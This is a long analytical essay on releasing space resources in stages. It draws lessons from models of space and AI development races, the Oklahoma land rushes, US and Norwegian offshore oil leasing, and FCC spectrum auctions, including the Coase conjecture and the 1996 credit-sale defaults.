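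Hanson's title suggests that a race would burn most of the available resources, but the model does not estimate the fraction. After studying the question, one participant in an online discussion estimated a roughly 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources. The participant pointed out that the loss could be less than a millionth of those resources if racers used only the light that stars gave off during the race. Forethought also considers the size of the waste very unclear.

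Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that speed itself would cost little compared with what settlers could reach. If a fraction p of the available mass becomes probes and the rest becomes energy to launch them, their speed is

c√(1 − p²),

where c is the speed of light. Burning half of the mass gives 87% of light speed, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. The returns fall off steeply, but in a race even a small gain can decide who wins. On a trip to Andromeda, a party that burned 99% would arrive about 12,500 years before one that burned 90%. Collisions with dust and gas eventually set a top speed, and after that racers can only send more probes, as if they were buying lottery tickets.

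If both sides can see each other's plans, Sandberg expects the richer one to win everywhere, because it can match every launch with a faster probe. The weaker side could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer side could do the same. Knowing this, the weaker side might not race, which would save resources, or it might launch early and in secret.

Collecting resources from nearby stars could overturn this result. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years if it also went straight there, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first collects resources from the stars around it. This works only if it collects for between seven and forty years. A party that secretly took a few stars just outside the solar system could therefore overtake a rival that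 had respected the boundary, so the part of the remainder nearest the solar system needs to be guarded most carefully.

A tiny gain in speed can make up for a year's delay, so strong parties have a reason to wait for better technology. But a weak party has a reason to go first if it expects to lose a fair race between mature technologies.

Sandberg's reassurance is only about the energy spent on speed. He warns that settlers who set out under bad rules, or none, could still waste a great deal once they were too far apart to coordinate. He cites earlier work in which using resources early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. On that estimate, a race that made settlers afraid to save would do far more harm than the energy used for the launches.

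### Races for land

Governments on Earth have held races for unowned land. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, American settlers could get free land by living on it and farming it. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) is about the value people wasted by racing for such claims. Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 when farming becomes profitable in ten years, and living there before then costs a family $100 a year. If the first settler gets the plot, families will move in earlier and earlier to beat each other, until one moves in immediately and spends $1,000 on waiting, which is all the plot will be worth.

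At noon on 22 April 1889 the US government opened nearly two million acres in what is now central Oklahoma, land it had acquired from the Creek and Seminole nations. The first person to reach a plot could claim it. Some people, who became known as Sooners, hid in the territory beforehand, although the law barred anyone who entered early from getting land.

*Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) covers over 73,000 claims from five rushes and one lottery. People raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. This fits the contest model, in which each side buys twice as much effort when the price of effort halves, and so spends the same amount. Cheaper rockets would therefore not necessarily make a race for the stars less wasteful.

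Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, concluded that participants in Oklahoma's rushes and lottery lost some, and perhaps all, of the benefit of the free land, though the costs of the two methods differed. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (2020) used land grant and census records to show that historical accounts greatly overstate the number of people who took part in the rushes. If many plots had only one or two people racing for them, fewer people went home with nothing.

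A rush that looks wasteful to settlers may still be useful to a government. Allen and Leonard (2026) argue in *Why the Rush?* that homesteading drew millions of people into chosen areas and so established American sovereignty there without military force. A government that wanted to hold part of space might encourage a rush for the same reason, even if most of the settlers lost by it. Their argument makes homesteading look more sensible for the United States, but it also makes homesteading an alarming precedent for any power that wants to leave the remainder undivided.

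### Races to build AI

A race for space would probably begin as a race for the AI systems that could win it. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of a race for AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The team that finishes first wins, unless its carelessness causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

In a race between two teams with a known lead, the lead L is how much extra care the leader could take without falling behind. Enmity, e, is 1 if losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if the rival's victory is as good as winning. The leader can maintain a safety level of L/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when e is 1, 50% when e is 0.4, and zero when e is 0.2.

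Promising the loser a share of space would lower e. If the winner kept 70% and the loser got 30%, and both valued resources in proportion to their amount, e would fall from 1 to 0.57 and the chance of disaster from 80% to 65%. Equal shares would remove the reason to cut corners on safety. The model is crude, since real developers compete over many rounds and can learn about safety as they go. But it shows why a share for the loser could matter years before anyone reaches another star.

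A more recent toy game, from an online discussion among AI safety researchers, shows how such a promise could go wrong when it satisfies only one side. Winning is worth 3 to either party. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. Each in turn can gamble, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both get nothing. If neither gambles, each is equally likely to win. B would gamble, since gambling is worth 1.8 to B (0.6 × 3) and waiting is worth only 1.5. A moves first and can foresee this. For A, gambling is worth 1.8, waiting for B to gamble is worth 1.2, and letting B win is worth 2, so A surrenders.

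The surrender avoids a disaster but rewards the party that was willing to risk one. A country that had secured a comfortable share of space might likewise give in to a reckless rival without such a share. Any guarantee should therefore give both sides something to lose.

### Jockeying for a later division or grabbing before a final one

*AI 2040* and its critic both warn of a race, but they locate it differently. According to the critic, the scenario's supplement warns that if people expect to divide the future by bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. This is an argument against leaving the terms of later rounds open.

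The critic replies that basing permanent ownership on existing wealth creates the same problem. If people think they will keep forever whatever they hold at the cut-off, they have a reason to take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The critic sees early signs of this in jokes about escaping the permanent underclass, though jokes are weak evidence of how people would behave.

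Both arguments are sound, because in both cases people can increase their share through effort. The contest model can include this. Let m be the fraction of the remainder that the agreement awards by strength, even if everyone obeys it. The prize is then

(1 − f)(q + (1 − q)m).

With a tiny first tranche and a 10% chance that the reserve fails, the prize is 10% of the universe when m is 0, 55% when m is 0.5, and 100% when m is 1. Even a perfectly reliable reserve would not prevent a race if the strongest party expected to win every later negotiation.

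Dividing the whole universe at once, permanently and in proportion to existing wealth, would make people compete for all of it before an early deadline. If everyone now alive received an equal, permanent share instead, people would gain nothing by growing stronger first, except the chance to break the agreement or buy other people's shares. Whether a race starts therefore depends more on whether shares are tied to wealth or power than on the size and date of the first tranche.

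### Rules that would weaken a race

The most direct remedy is to fix the shares of later tranches in advance, on a basis that neither strength nor early arrival can change. 80,000 Hours suggests that allocating property in advance could be an especially promising alternative to simple delay, which may require more agreement between countries than is feasible. Fixed shares would reduce m to zero but would not change q, so the threat of losing future shares would still matter.

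In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. They suggest it may be the least disruptive way to support people once human skills have lost most of their economic value. If the distribution settled everyone's rights at the start and delivered them slowly, nobody could win a larger allotment later by growing stronger. But trading would start another race, because investors could compete to buy rights before the owners knew the rights' value. If newcomers could claim rights too, digital minds would also race to copy themselves.

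A lottery could decide which regions each claimant gets, so arriving first would bring no advantage. Oklahoma's experience suggests that people would still spend something on taking part. The greater danger is that a powerful state might get a bad draw, reject the result and launch its probes anyway. Many small draws would make a very bad result unlikely.

An agreement could also refuse to recognise any settlement founded before its region opened. The rule against Sooners did this on paper, and officials could evict them. At another star, eviction might be impossible, and a settler who expected to stay for a billion years would not care much about lacking legal title. Refusing recognition would work better against settlers who needed to trade with everyone else.

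Limits on speed or launch energy would stop rivals from burning ever more fuel to arrive slightly earlier. The AI that Forethought wants on every probe could enforce these limits, but one party that launched without it could outrun everyone who obeyed. A limit could also reduce how much space humanity settles if alien civilisations are expanding towards us. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Hanson and others in which humanity would meet aliens in 200 million to two billion years. By then, settlers who travelled 1% more slowly would have covered about 3% less space.

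Openness is the hardest remedy to judge. In Sandberg's analysis, a weaker party that can see it will lose has little reason to race. But in the 2013 AI race model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities take greater risks on average, because rivals who learn they are closely matched cut corners. Governments might therefore share what they know about launchers and probes while keeping some details of their AI progress private. But launchers would be only part of a rival's strength, and a government that could not see the other side's AI progress would have trouble believing that it was not about to lose.

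## What offshore oil and gas lease sales show

The United States has sold drilling rights on its continental shelf in rounds since 1954, and companies do not race to drill tracts it has not yet released. Economists can use records of the bids, wells and production to check how the size of a round affects prices and who gains from having taken part in an earlier round.

### How a tract is released

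Since 1978 the law has required the Interior Department to keep a five-year programme of lease sales, with the size, timing and location of each. The Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2026) describes how officials ask companies, states and the public for comments, then publish a draft that considers every available area. Two more versions follow, and each can drop sales but not add any. The last goes to the President and Congress for at least 60 days before the Secretary of the Interior may approve it. The whole process usually takes two or three years and can remove most of the proposed sales. The first draft of the current programme, in 2018, proposed 47 sales, and the version approved in 2023 had three.

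Before a sale, companies may survey the tracts, which cover up to nine square miles each, but they may not drill. Each company submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder pays what it offered, and later pays a royalty on anything it produces. Officials have 90 days to accept or reject a bid, according to the *National OCS Program Development Overview* by BOEM, the bureau that long ran the sales. Rejecting a bid and waiting seems to bring in more money. The Project On Government Oversight's *Interior Gives Oil Companies Discounts on Drilling Rights* reports that tracts whose high bids officials rejected later sold for more than twice as much on average. That figure presumably leaves out tracts that never sold.

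A lease has an initial term of five to ten years. If the company has not begun exploring by then, the tract goes back to the government, which can offer it again. If the company finds oil or gas, it keeps the tract for as long as production continues. *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* (Haile, Hendricks and Porter, 2010) found that half of the productive tracts sold between 1983 and 1987 were still producing in 2006.

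A company can learn a lot about its own tracts from a neighbour's well, so each would like another to drill first. On early leases, companies often waited until the five-year deadline was close and then drilled at the same time, duplicating one another's work. A space agreement that took back unused claims after a fixed period might lead to the same delay and duplication.

### The change in 1983

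Until 1983, companies nominated the tracts they wanted and the Interior Department offered a selection. That year the department began to offer almost every unleased tract in a region at once, a system called area-wide leasing. The first such sale covered almost 38 million acres, compared with a previous record of 2.8 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Research Shows Federal Oil Leasing and Royalty Income a Raw Deal for Taxpayers* (2010).

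The table uses Haile and colleagues' figures for the Gulf of Mexico, with money in 1982 dollars.

| | 1954–1982 | 1983–1987 | 1988–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts offered per year | 250 | 14,200 | 12,000 |
| Tracts sold per year | 120 | 690 | 740 |
| Bids per tract that received any | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average high bid | $15.1 million | $2.7 million | $0.5 million |
| Total winning bids per year | $1.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
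| Share of sold tracts ever drilled | 64% | 42% | 27% |

In the first five years, companies bought almost six times as many tracts a year for about the same total amount, as one would expect if they had fixed budgets. One small company told government auditors that most bidders bring a limited sum to a sale and offer less per acre when they spread it over more tracts.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared the first ten area-wide sales, in all regions, with 20 earlier ones in *Early Assessment Of Interior's Area-Wide Program For Leasing Offshore Lands* (1985). The average price fell from $2,624 an acre to $686, and bids per tract fell from 2.44 to 1.65. Oil prices had also dropped, so GAO used regression analysis to separate the causes. It attributed a loss of about half a bid per tract to the new system. Each extra bid was associated with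 a price about $1,082 an acre higher, so losing half a bid cost the government about $541 an acre. Over 13 million acres, the loss was $7 billion, or $5.4 billion after allowing for the eight years the old system would have needed to lease as much.

That $541 is only 28% of the fall in price. Analysts inside the Interior Department blamed oil prices for 70% of the fall on low-value tracts in expensive regions and 50% on other tracts. This left 30% to 50% for everything else, including the new system, so the two estimates were closer than the dispute over them suggests. Texas went further, arguing that the government had directly caused the lower bids by flooding the market. Joseph Stiglitz and another economist supplied affidavits in support.

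GAO's baseline and method both have weaknesses. The earlier sales in the baseline all took place after November 1979, when companies expected oil prices to keep rising and bid more than ever before. Haile and colleagues calculate that buyers in 1980–1982 lost about $12 million per tract. Good tracts also attract more bidders and higher bids, so the $1,082 probably includes some effect of tract quality that the regression could not measure.

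The tracts also got worse. Under the old system, at least one company had usually nominated a tract, so other bidders knew it looked promising. But worse tracts can't explain why the government's share of their value fell. By Haile and colleagues' figures, the government received 89% of the value of tracts sold between 1954 and 1972, after drilling costs, through bids and royalties, but only 46% for tracts sold between 1983 and 1987. These figures value oil at its price on the day of the sale. Prices later fell, so the companies' actual profits were smaller, but I still think the larger sales substantially reduced the government's bargaining power.

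The Interior Department replied that faster leasing would bring in royalties and taxes sooner. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (1986) disagreed that this would make up the loss and objected to the department's assumptions about the discount rate. But the new system did speed up exploration. Five years of area-wide sales in the Gulf yielded 592 productive tracts, compared with 1,121 from the previous 29 years of sales.

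Critics also said that only multinational companies could afford to survey such large areas, but the evidence is mixed. GAO found no significant change in small companies' share of high bids, and Haile and colleagues found that bidding became much less concentrated overall. But a few large companies still dominated in deep water, where a tract costs far more to develop. Distant star systems would probably be more like deep water in this respect.

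### What the neighbours know

One of the main arguments for dividing space in stages is that people can learn between rounds, but what they learn may stay private. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988), Hendricks and Porter studied sales from 1959 to 1969 of tracts next to ones where companies had already found oil or gas. Companies that owned the adjacent tracts had results from drilling there, while other bidders had only surveys and whatever production they could observe.

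These tracts were worth more than twice as much on average as tracts in undrilled areas, yet they attracted fewer bidders, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.5. Outsiders had good reason to hold back, because they would tend to win when the neighbour knew the tract was poor, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Neighbours won most of the profitable tracts and kept about 44% of their value, while outsiders roughly broke even.

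In Hendricks and Porter's model, a neighbour that knows a tract is worth h bids

E[H | H < h],

the average value of all the tracts worth less than h. (This assumes that the tract is worth the same to everyone and that the bid is above the government's minimum.) Suppose values are spread evenly from zero to $100 million. A neighbour with an $80 million tract bids $40 million. An outsider who bids $40 million beats the neighbour only on tracts worth less than $80 million, which are worth $40 million on average, so the outsider breaks even. Outsiders must still bid unpredictably, since otherwise the neighbour could offer next to nothing. The seller ends up with two thirds of the total value and the neighbour with one third.

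In this model, the neighbour's profit is the same however many outsiders bid, as long as there is at least one, so adding more doesn't help the seller. Admitting new claimants to a later round of a space auction would therefore do little to reduce the advantage of those who had already explored neighbouring areas.

Competition between neighbours could remove it, but they seem to have avoided competing. Of 74 tracts with several neighbouring owners, only 17 received bids from more than one of them. Neighbours also bid lower when there were more of them, although competition should have raised their bids. Joint bidding was legal at the time, so some of this coordination may have been open.

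Neighbours kept their advantage in deep water. For 1988–1992, Haile and colleagues found that neighbours won 93% of the deep-water tracts they bid on, at an average profit of $8.3 million. Buyers lost a little money on tracts where no neighbour bid. In shallow water, which companies knew well by then, neighbours made no profit on average. As a staged release goes on, almost all the remaining tracts end up next to one already sold. In these sales, the share of such tracts rose from 66% in 1983–1987 to 91% ten years later.

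Companies that foresaw this had a reason to pay more for their first tracts, so the government probably got some of the neighbours' profits in advance. It would get nothing in advance if it gave the first tranche away in equal shares.

Publishing information can narrow the gap. *Information Design in Common Value Auction With Moral Hazard* (2026) shows that winners are more likely to explore a tract when the published losing bids were high, which suggests that they learn from their rivals' estimates. But the paper concerns information released after an auction. To help outsiders in the next round, a space agreement would have to make owners publish, before the bidding began, what their probes had found beyond their borders.

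### Who controls the timetable

An official can cancel a scheduled lease sale, but adding one takes an act of Congress or a new programme. For decades this made delay easier than release. GAO reported in 1981 that sales planned for 1975–1980 in seven Alaskan areas had been delayed by up to six years. From 1982 until 2008, Congress used its annual spending laws to bar leasing in many offshore areas.

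Presidents can close areas as well, and they have repeatedly undone one another's decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Oil and Gas Development* (2026), the Biden administration published orders on 17 January 2025 that closed parts of the Atlantic, the Pacific, the Gulf and the Bering Sea indefinitely. President Trump rescinded them three days later. A federal court had earlier ruled that a president cannot reopen an area that a predecessor closed, but a higher court set that ruling aside. Another federal court has since ruled that a president cannot close an area in a way that binds successors. If the second court's view prevails, a later president will be able to undo any American reserve created by presidential order.

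The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. In 2020 Trump closed the eastern Gulf until 2032, and *Fault Lines in Offshore Energy Policy* (Malinsky, 2026) describes opposition from both parties to the Trump administration's latest plans.

President Biden's 2021 pause on leasing pushed one Gulf sale from March to November, according to *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2022). The Interior Department cancelled three more sales in May 2022, but in August Congress ordered it to hold them. The 2025 budget law requires 36 sales by 2040, 30 in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet, according to BOEM. JPT's *Interior Department Rolls Out New Offshore Leasing Plan* gives the Gulf dates as every March and August from 2026. Officials can no longer delay these sales by leaving them out of the programme.

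The sales have gone ahead, but buyers have lost interest. The first, in December 2025, brought high bids of $300 million for 181 tracts, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Advances American Offshore Energy Dominance with First Lease Sale* (2025). The second, in March 2026, raised $47 million for 25 tracts. In August the government offered 81 million acres, more than from 1954 to 1982 combined, and companies bid on 0.4% of them. War with Iran had by then sent oil prices to four-year highs, according to MarineLink's *Gulf of Mexico Lease Sale Attracts $82.7 Million in High Bids* (2026). Even so, the March and August sales appear to be the two weakest in the Gulf since at least 2013, according to Bikales's *Interior raises $82.7M in Gulf oil and gas lease sale* (2026).

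The guaranteed schedule may be part of the reason, because a company that skips one sale can bid for nearly the same tracts five or seven months later. But December's sale was the first in the Gulf in two years, so it probably met pent-up demand. Three sales are too few to separate these explanations.

The Department of the Interior also wants to replace the current five-year programme. Its draft replacement has 34 sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2025). The department's *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025) set a target of October 2026 for the new programme, but in mid-October it was still in preparation.

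### Norway's slower opening

Norway has opened its continental shelf area by area. Its first licensing round, in 1965, covered only the North Sea south of the 62nd parallel, and companies received 22 licences for 78 blocks. Exploration farther north began in 1980. After a study of the likely effects on the environment, fishing and local communities, parliament decides whether to open a new region. Since 2003 the government has held yearly rounds in well-explored areas and separate, less regular rounds in little-explored ones.

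In Norway, ministers choose which companies get licences based on their expertise, their finances and the surveys and drilling they promise to do, rather than on who bids the most. This gives the state more control over who explores and how fast, but it also leaves more to the ministers' judgement and produces no bids to show what a licence was worth.

Starting small let Norway set better terms for itself after Ekofisk, a giant oil field, was discovered in 1969. Norway founded a state oil company in 1972 and soon required that the company have at least half of each new licence. It could do this because it had kept back most of its continental shelf while it knew little about what was there. It also introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, which raised more money from the early licences. A space authority could likewise improve the terms of later tranches, but it could tax the first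 one only if the owners were still under its jurisdiction.

Norwegian governments have kept most of the waters off the Lofoten islands closed for many years, even though the oil industry wanted to explore them. They often did so because a small party made the closure a condition of supporting the government. A reserve can therefore last without general agreement if its defenders hold the balance of power.

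### From the seabed to the stars

The experience of 1983 is most relevant to schemes in which people can sell their claims. If billions of people received tickets to galaxies on the same day, buyers would have to spread their money over all the tickets, as oil companies did, and the sellers would get very little. Smaller batches would raise the price of each ticket, provided buyers believed that the rest would be held back. This effect would disappear if everyone had an equal share that they couldn't sell.

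The neighbours' advantage would matter even without sales. Telescopes on Earth can measure a star's brightness, but a nearby settler would know much more about its planets, and so which ones to ask for in the next round. In the scheme with shells 1,000 light-years thick, only settlers near the boundary would have this advantage, whereas choosing galaxies at random would give it to early owners almost everywhere.

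The political record is less encouraging for long schedules. American policy on the same waters has reversed several times within a few decades, even though the country has a single constitution and courts to settle disputes. A treaty among rival powers would be harder to amend, so one new president could not easily change it, but any of those powers could still withdraw.

The feature of offshore leasing that carries over least to space is the government's ability to keep companies off unleased tracts between sales. International law gives a coastal state exclusive rights to the resources of the seabed out to at least 200 nautical miles. A drilling platform is easy to find, and a company that put one on an unleased tract would face the state's courts and, if necessary, its coast guard. Beyond national waters, The Metals Company could look for a friendlier regulator, but a company that wants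 oil from the American shelf has to deal with the United States. The government can therefore sell a tract late, refuse a low bid or close a whole region for decades without losing the oil to someone else.

Nobody owns the stars in this way, and no authority could yet keep people off them. Getting unused tracts back depends on the same power to exclude people, since an expired lease is worth something to the government only if the company leaves. Oil companies also stay much weaker than the state they rent from, whereas a settler with a whole star system might not stay weaker than the authority that granted it. Oil companies' willingness to wait for the next lease sale is therefore very weak evidence that rival powers would wait for the next tranche.

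## What radio spectrum auctions show

Governments also release radio spectrum in stages. Spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and data. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has managed all non-federal use of it since 1934 and has auctioned licences since 1994. Most of the spectrum it sells now already has users, unlike an unleased oil tract, so the FCC has had to find ways to take back what earlier officials handed out.

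### Why spectrum comes out slowly

Phone companies can't use a new band, or range of frequencies, until manufacturers make equipment for it and, usually, its existing users leave. The upper C-band, part of which the FCC will auction in April 2027, carries television and radio programmes from satellites to local stations. The FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026) sets out how satellite companies will leave most of the band and offers rebates for better aircraft altimeters, which work at nearby frequencies. *FCC Sends 2027 Upper C-Band Auction Plan Into Motion* (Langan, 2026) reports that satellite users in the 75 largest markets have until December 2030 to move, almost nine years after phone companies began using the lower C-band in January 2022.

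Before it held auctions, the FCC awarded licences by lottery, which Congress authorised in 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) notes that, in one case, checking the applicants took 20 months. Some winners wanted only to resell their licences at a large profit. A lottery for star systems would probably attract similar entrants if winners could resell them.

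### Selling related licences together

In 1994 the FCC introduced the simultaneous ascending auction, in which bidding on many licences opens at once. In each round, companies can raise the highest bid on any licence, and bidding on all of them stays open until a round passes with no new bids. A company that stops bidding loses the right to bid later, so it can't wait to see what its rivals bid before joining in. The first such auction sold ten paging licences for $617 million.

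Suppose two licences are interchangeable, and three companies that want one each value a licence at $100 million, $80 million and $60 million. If the FCC auctions both at the same time, each company bids on whichever is cheaper, so the two prices rise together. The third company drops out at $60 million, and the other two each get a licence for about that price.

If the FCC sells two identical licences one after the other, companies bidding on the first have to guess what the second will cost. Suppose there are three companies, and the two that value a licence most both expect the second to sell for $30 million. They stop bidding on the first at that price, and the third company, which values a licence at $60 million, gets it for slightly more. The other two then compete for the second licence, which sells for about $80 million because that is what a licence is worth to the losing bidder.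 The winner pays more than twice as much as the third company did for the same thing, and the loser has no licence even though it values one more than the third company does.

Selling all the licences at once works less well when some are worth more as a pair. A company might value two neighbouring licences at $100 million together but only $20 million each. If it has the highest bid on one, at $30 million, and the price of the other passes $80 million, it will give up on the second and have to pay $30 million for a licence it values at $20 million. Economists call this the exposure problem.

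A staged division creates the same risk between rounds. Someone who wanted a group of neighbouring stars could get half of them in one tranche and lose the rest a century later. Putting stars or galaxies that belong together in the same tranche would help.

The FCC will use a newer format in 2027. Companies first bid for a number of interchangeable blocks, and the price rises until they want no more blocks than are available. They then bid for particular frequencies. A space agreement could similarly settle how many star systems of a given kind each claimant gets before anyone argues about which ones.

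### The Coase conjecture

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell spectrum instead of giving it away. In 1972 he described a problem facing the only seller of something durable. A person who owned all the land in a country would earn most by selling part of it at a high price and keeping the rest off the market. But after those sales, they could earn a little more by selling another part at a lower price, and then another. Buyers who foresaw this would wait, so the owner would have to charge less from the start. The Coase conjecture is that if the owner can cut the price quickly enough, the opening price falls almost to what it would be in a competitive market.

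The size of the effect depends on the time between sales. Suppose buyers want one claim each, the values they put on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and claims cost the seller nothing. A seller who could promise to hold only one sale would charge 50. If the seller can always hold another round, and a dollar one round away is worth d times as much to everyone as a dollar now, the opening price in the standard model is

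100·s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − d).

The table assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year, so d is about 0.97 when rounds are a year apart.

| Time between rounds | Opening price | Seller's total income, compared with a single sale at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 49 | 99% |
| 10 years | 34 | 67% |
| 1 year | 15 | 29% |
| 1 month | 5 | 9% |

A space authority would lose almost nothing if it released tranches a century apart, but most of its pricing power if it released them a year apart. More patient buyers would be more willing to wait for later tranches, so if they discounted the future by only 0.1% a year, the opening price would be 24 even with a century between rounds. Buyers' patience makes withheld tranches a good deterrent against cheating, but it also lowers the price of the first tranche.

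The model assumes that later claims are as good as early ones, which is unlikely in space. A claim near the Sun would be useful long before a claim on a distant galaxy, and would keep some of its price however many galaxies were still to be released. Where the claims are similar, people who sold their share of the first tranche would get less for it if they and the buyers knew that much more would be released later.

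Planned later releases would give rivals less reason to race for the first tranche, because it would soon stop being scarce. But a patient buyer could collect claims cheaply and then lobby to stop those releases, which would make the claims much more valuable.

Coase suggested leasing as one solution. A landlord who puts too much land on the market lowers their own rents, so tenants have less reason to fear a glut. An authority that leased out the first tranche would likewise lose some rent if it released the second too soon. It could also bind itself to a schedule, although the record of offshore leases suggests that governments can easily change schedules.

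### The 1996 sale on credit

In 1996 the FCC set aside a group of mobile phone licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments. The smallest got a 25% discount and could pay 10% at the start and the rest over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Winning bids came to $10.2 billion after discounts. Per person covered, that was more than twice what larger companies had paid for similar licences a year earlier.

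Credit encourages high bids when a buyer can default. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth $150 million or $50 million. A company that must pay in full should bid no more than $100 million. If it can instead pay 10% down, and default at no further cost if the licence turns out to be worth only $50 million, it can bid up to $136 million and still break even on average.

Many of the winners could not pay. The largest, NextWave, had bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and sold them again in 2001, in an auction that raised almost $17 billion. But in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from cancelling a bankrupt company's licences for failure to pay. NextWave and the FCC settled in 2004, eight years after the original auction, and the company sold much of its spectrum to larger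 rivals.

The FCC now demands the money much sooner. Bidding in its latest spectrum auction ended on 23 June 2026, and winners had to pay a fifth by 13 July and the rest by 27 July. According to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), a company that defaults owes any shortfall if the licence later sells for less, plus 20% of its own bid or the later winning bid, whichever is lower. Even so, some buyers have failed to complete their purchases. According to Telecompetitor's *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction*, the licences in the 2026 auction were left over from one in 2014, after winners had defaulted or withdrawn their bids.

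Claimants in space might also receive resources in return for promises, such as paying a share of their income or admitting inspectors, and they would have the same reason to promise too much. The FCC could not easily repossess a licence that existed only on paper, and repossessing a settled star system would be far harder.

### Paying broadcasters to leave

By the 2010s, television stations held frequencies that phone companies badly wanted, because signals at those frequencies travel far and pass through walls. The government had given most stations their licences free. Phone companies needed large unbroken blocks of spectrum. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) points out that if they had tried to buy the stations out, every station in a block could have demanded an exorbitant price.

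Congress removed this power in 2012. It guaranteed each station coverage of its area on some channel, but not necessarily its current one. If a station refused to sell, the FCC could move it to another channel, and buy out a different station if it needed to make room.

The FCC chose the sellers through a reverse auction, in which the price falls. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the opening offers were so high that any station would be happy to sell. The FCC then lowered the offers round by round, and stations could drop out at any time. Before lowering a station's offer, a computer checked whether that station could still fit on the air alongside those that had dropped out. If it couldn't, its offer stopped falling.

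In a city with two stations and room for only one, the first might drop out of the auction when the offer falls to $30 million and stay on the air. That leaves no room for the second, so it gets $30 million, even if it would have accepted $10 million. It gains nothing by overstating its minimum price, because that minimum doesn't determine what it gets.

A second auction sold the cleared spectrum to phone companies. If their bids didn't cover the cost of clearing it, the FCC tried again with a smaller amount. It first aimed to clear 126 megahertz, which would have required paying stations $86 billion. It ended up clearing two-thirds as much, 84 megahertz, for $10.05 billion, less than an eighth of the cost.

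Phone companies bid $19.8 billion, and about half of it went to 175 broadcasters. The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) set aside up to $1.75 billion more for moving costs, and at least $7.3 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit. Another 957 stations sold nothing but had to change channel, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*. They had 39 months from April 2017 to finish, so the whole process took more than eight years.

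A space agreement could copy the promise of "some channel" and guarantee each claimant an amount of space rather than particular stars. Officials could then rearrange the map until people settled. Once they had, the settlers would have the kind of bargaining power that Congress took from the stations, and they might refuse any price because there would be nowhere comparable to move them.

### Two years without a seller

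Congress has always set an end date for the FCC's power to auction spectrum. That power was due to expire in September 2022. Congress extended it four times, twice for only a week, before it lapsed on 9 March 2023 for the first time in 30 years. Members of both parties wanted to renew it but, according to the Congressional Research Service, could not agree on the other provisions in the same bills.

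The lapse affected past sales as well as future ones. T-Mobile had spent over $304 million at an auction in 2022, and PhoneArena's *Signed into law, Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" returns an important power* reports that the company was still waiting for its licences more than a year later. The FCC believed it had lost the power to issue them, and Congress had to pass a special law. Meanwhile, companies that needed more spectrum could buy it only from existing owners.

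In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's power to hold auctions until September 2034 and ordered the sale of 800 megahertz. The FCC has to find 300 of these, including at least 100 from the upper C-band by July 2027. The other 500 will come from frequencies that federal agencies use, with at least 200 due for auction within four years and the rest within eight. If that power lapses again, the law still lets the FCC issue licences it has already sold.

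A separate law from 2024 required the June 2026 auction of leftover licences, which raised $3.57 billion. Seven companies won 200 licences, but Verizon accounted for $3.16 billion of the bids, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. The FCC had issued 199 of the licences by late August, according to its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026).

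The upper C-band auction will start on 27 April 2027 and offer 160 megahertz. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*, calls it the first auction of new mobile spectrum since 2022 and reports that current users estimate that moving will cost $4.33 billion. The FCC has also scheduled an auction of 132 FM radio station permits for February 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Seeks Comment On Procedures For Auction* (2026).

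The Congressional Budget Office expects the 2025 law to raise over $85 billion by 2034 from auctioning 800 megahertz, or about $106 million per megahertz. Phone companies bid around $290 million per megahertz for the lower C-band. Buyers who know that all 800 megahertz are coming should pay less for each, as Coase would predict. But the bands also differ in quality and in how many users have to move, so the comparison is only suggestive.

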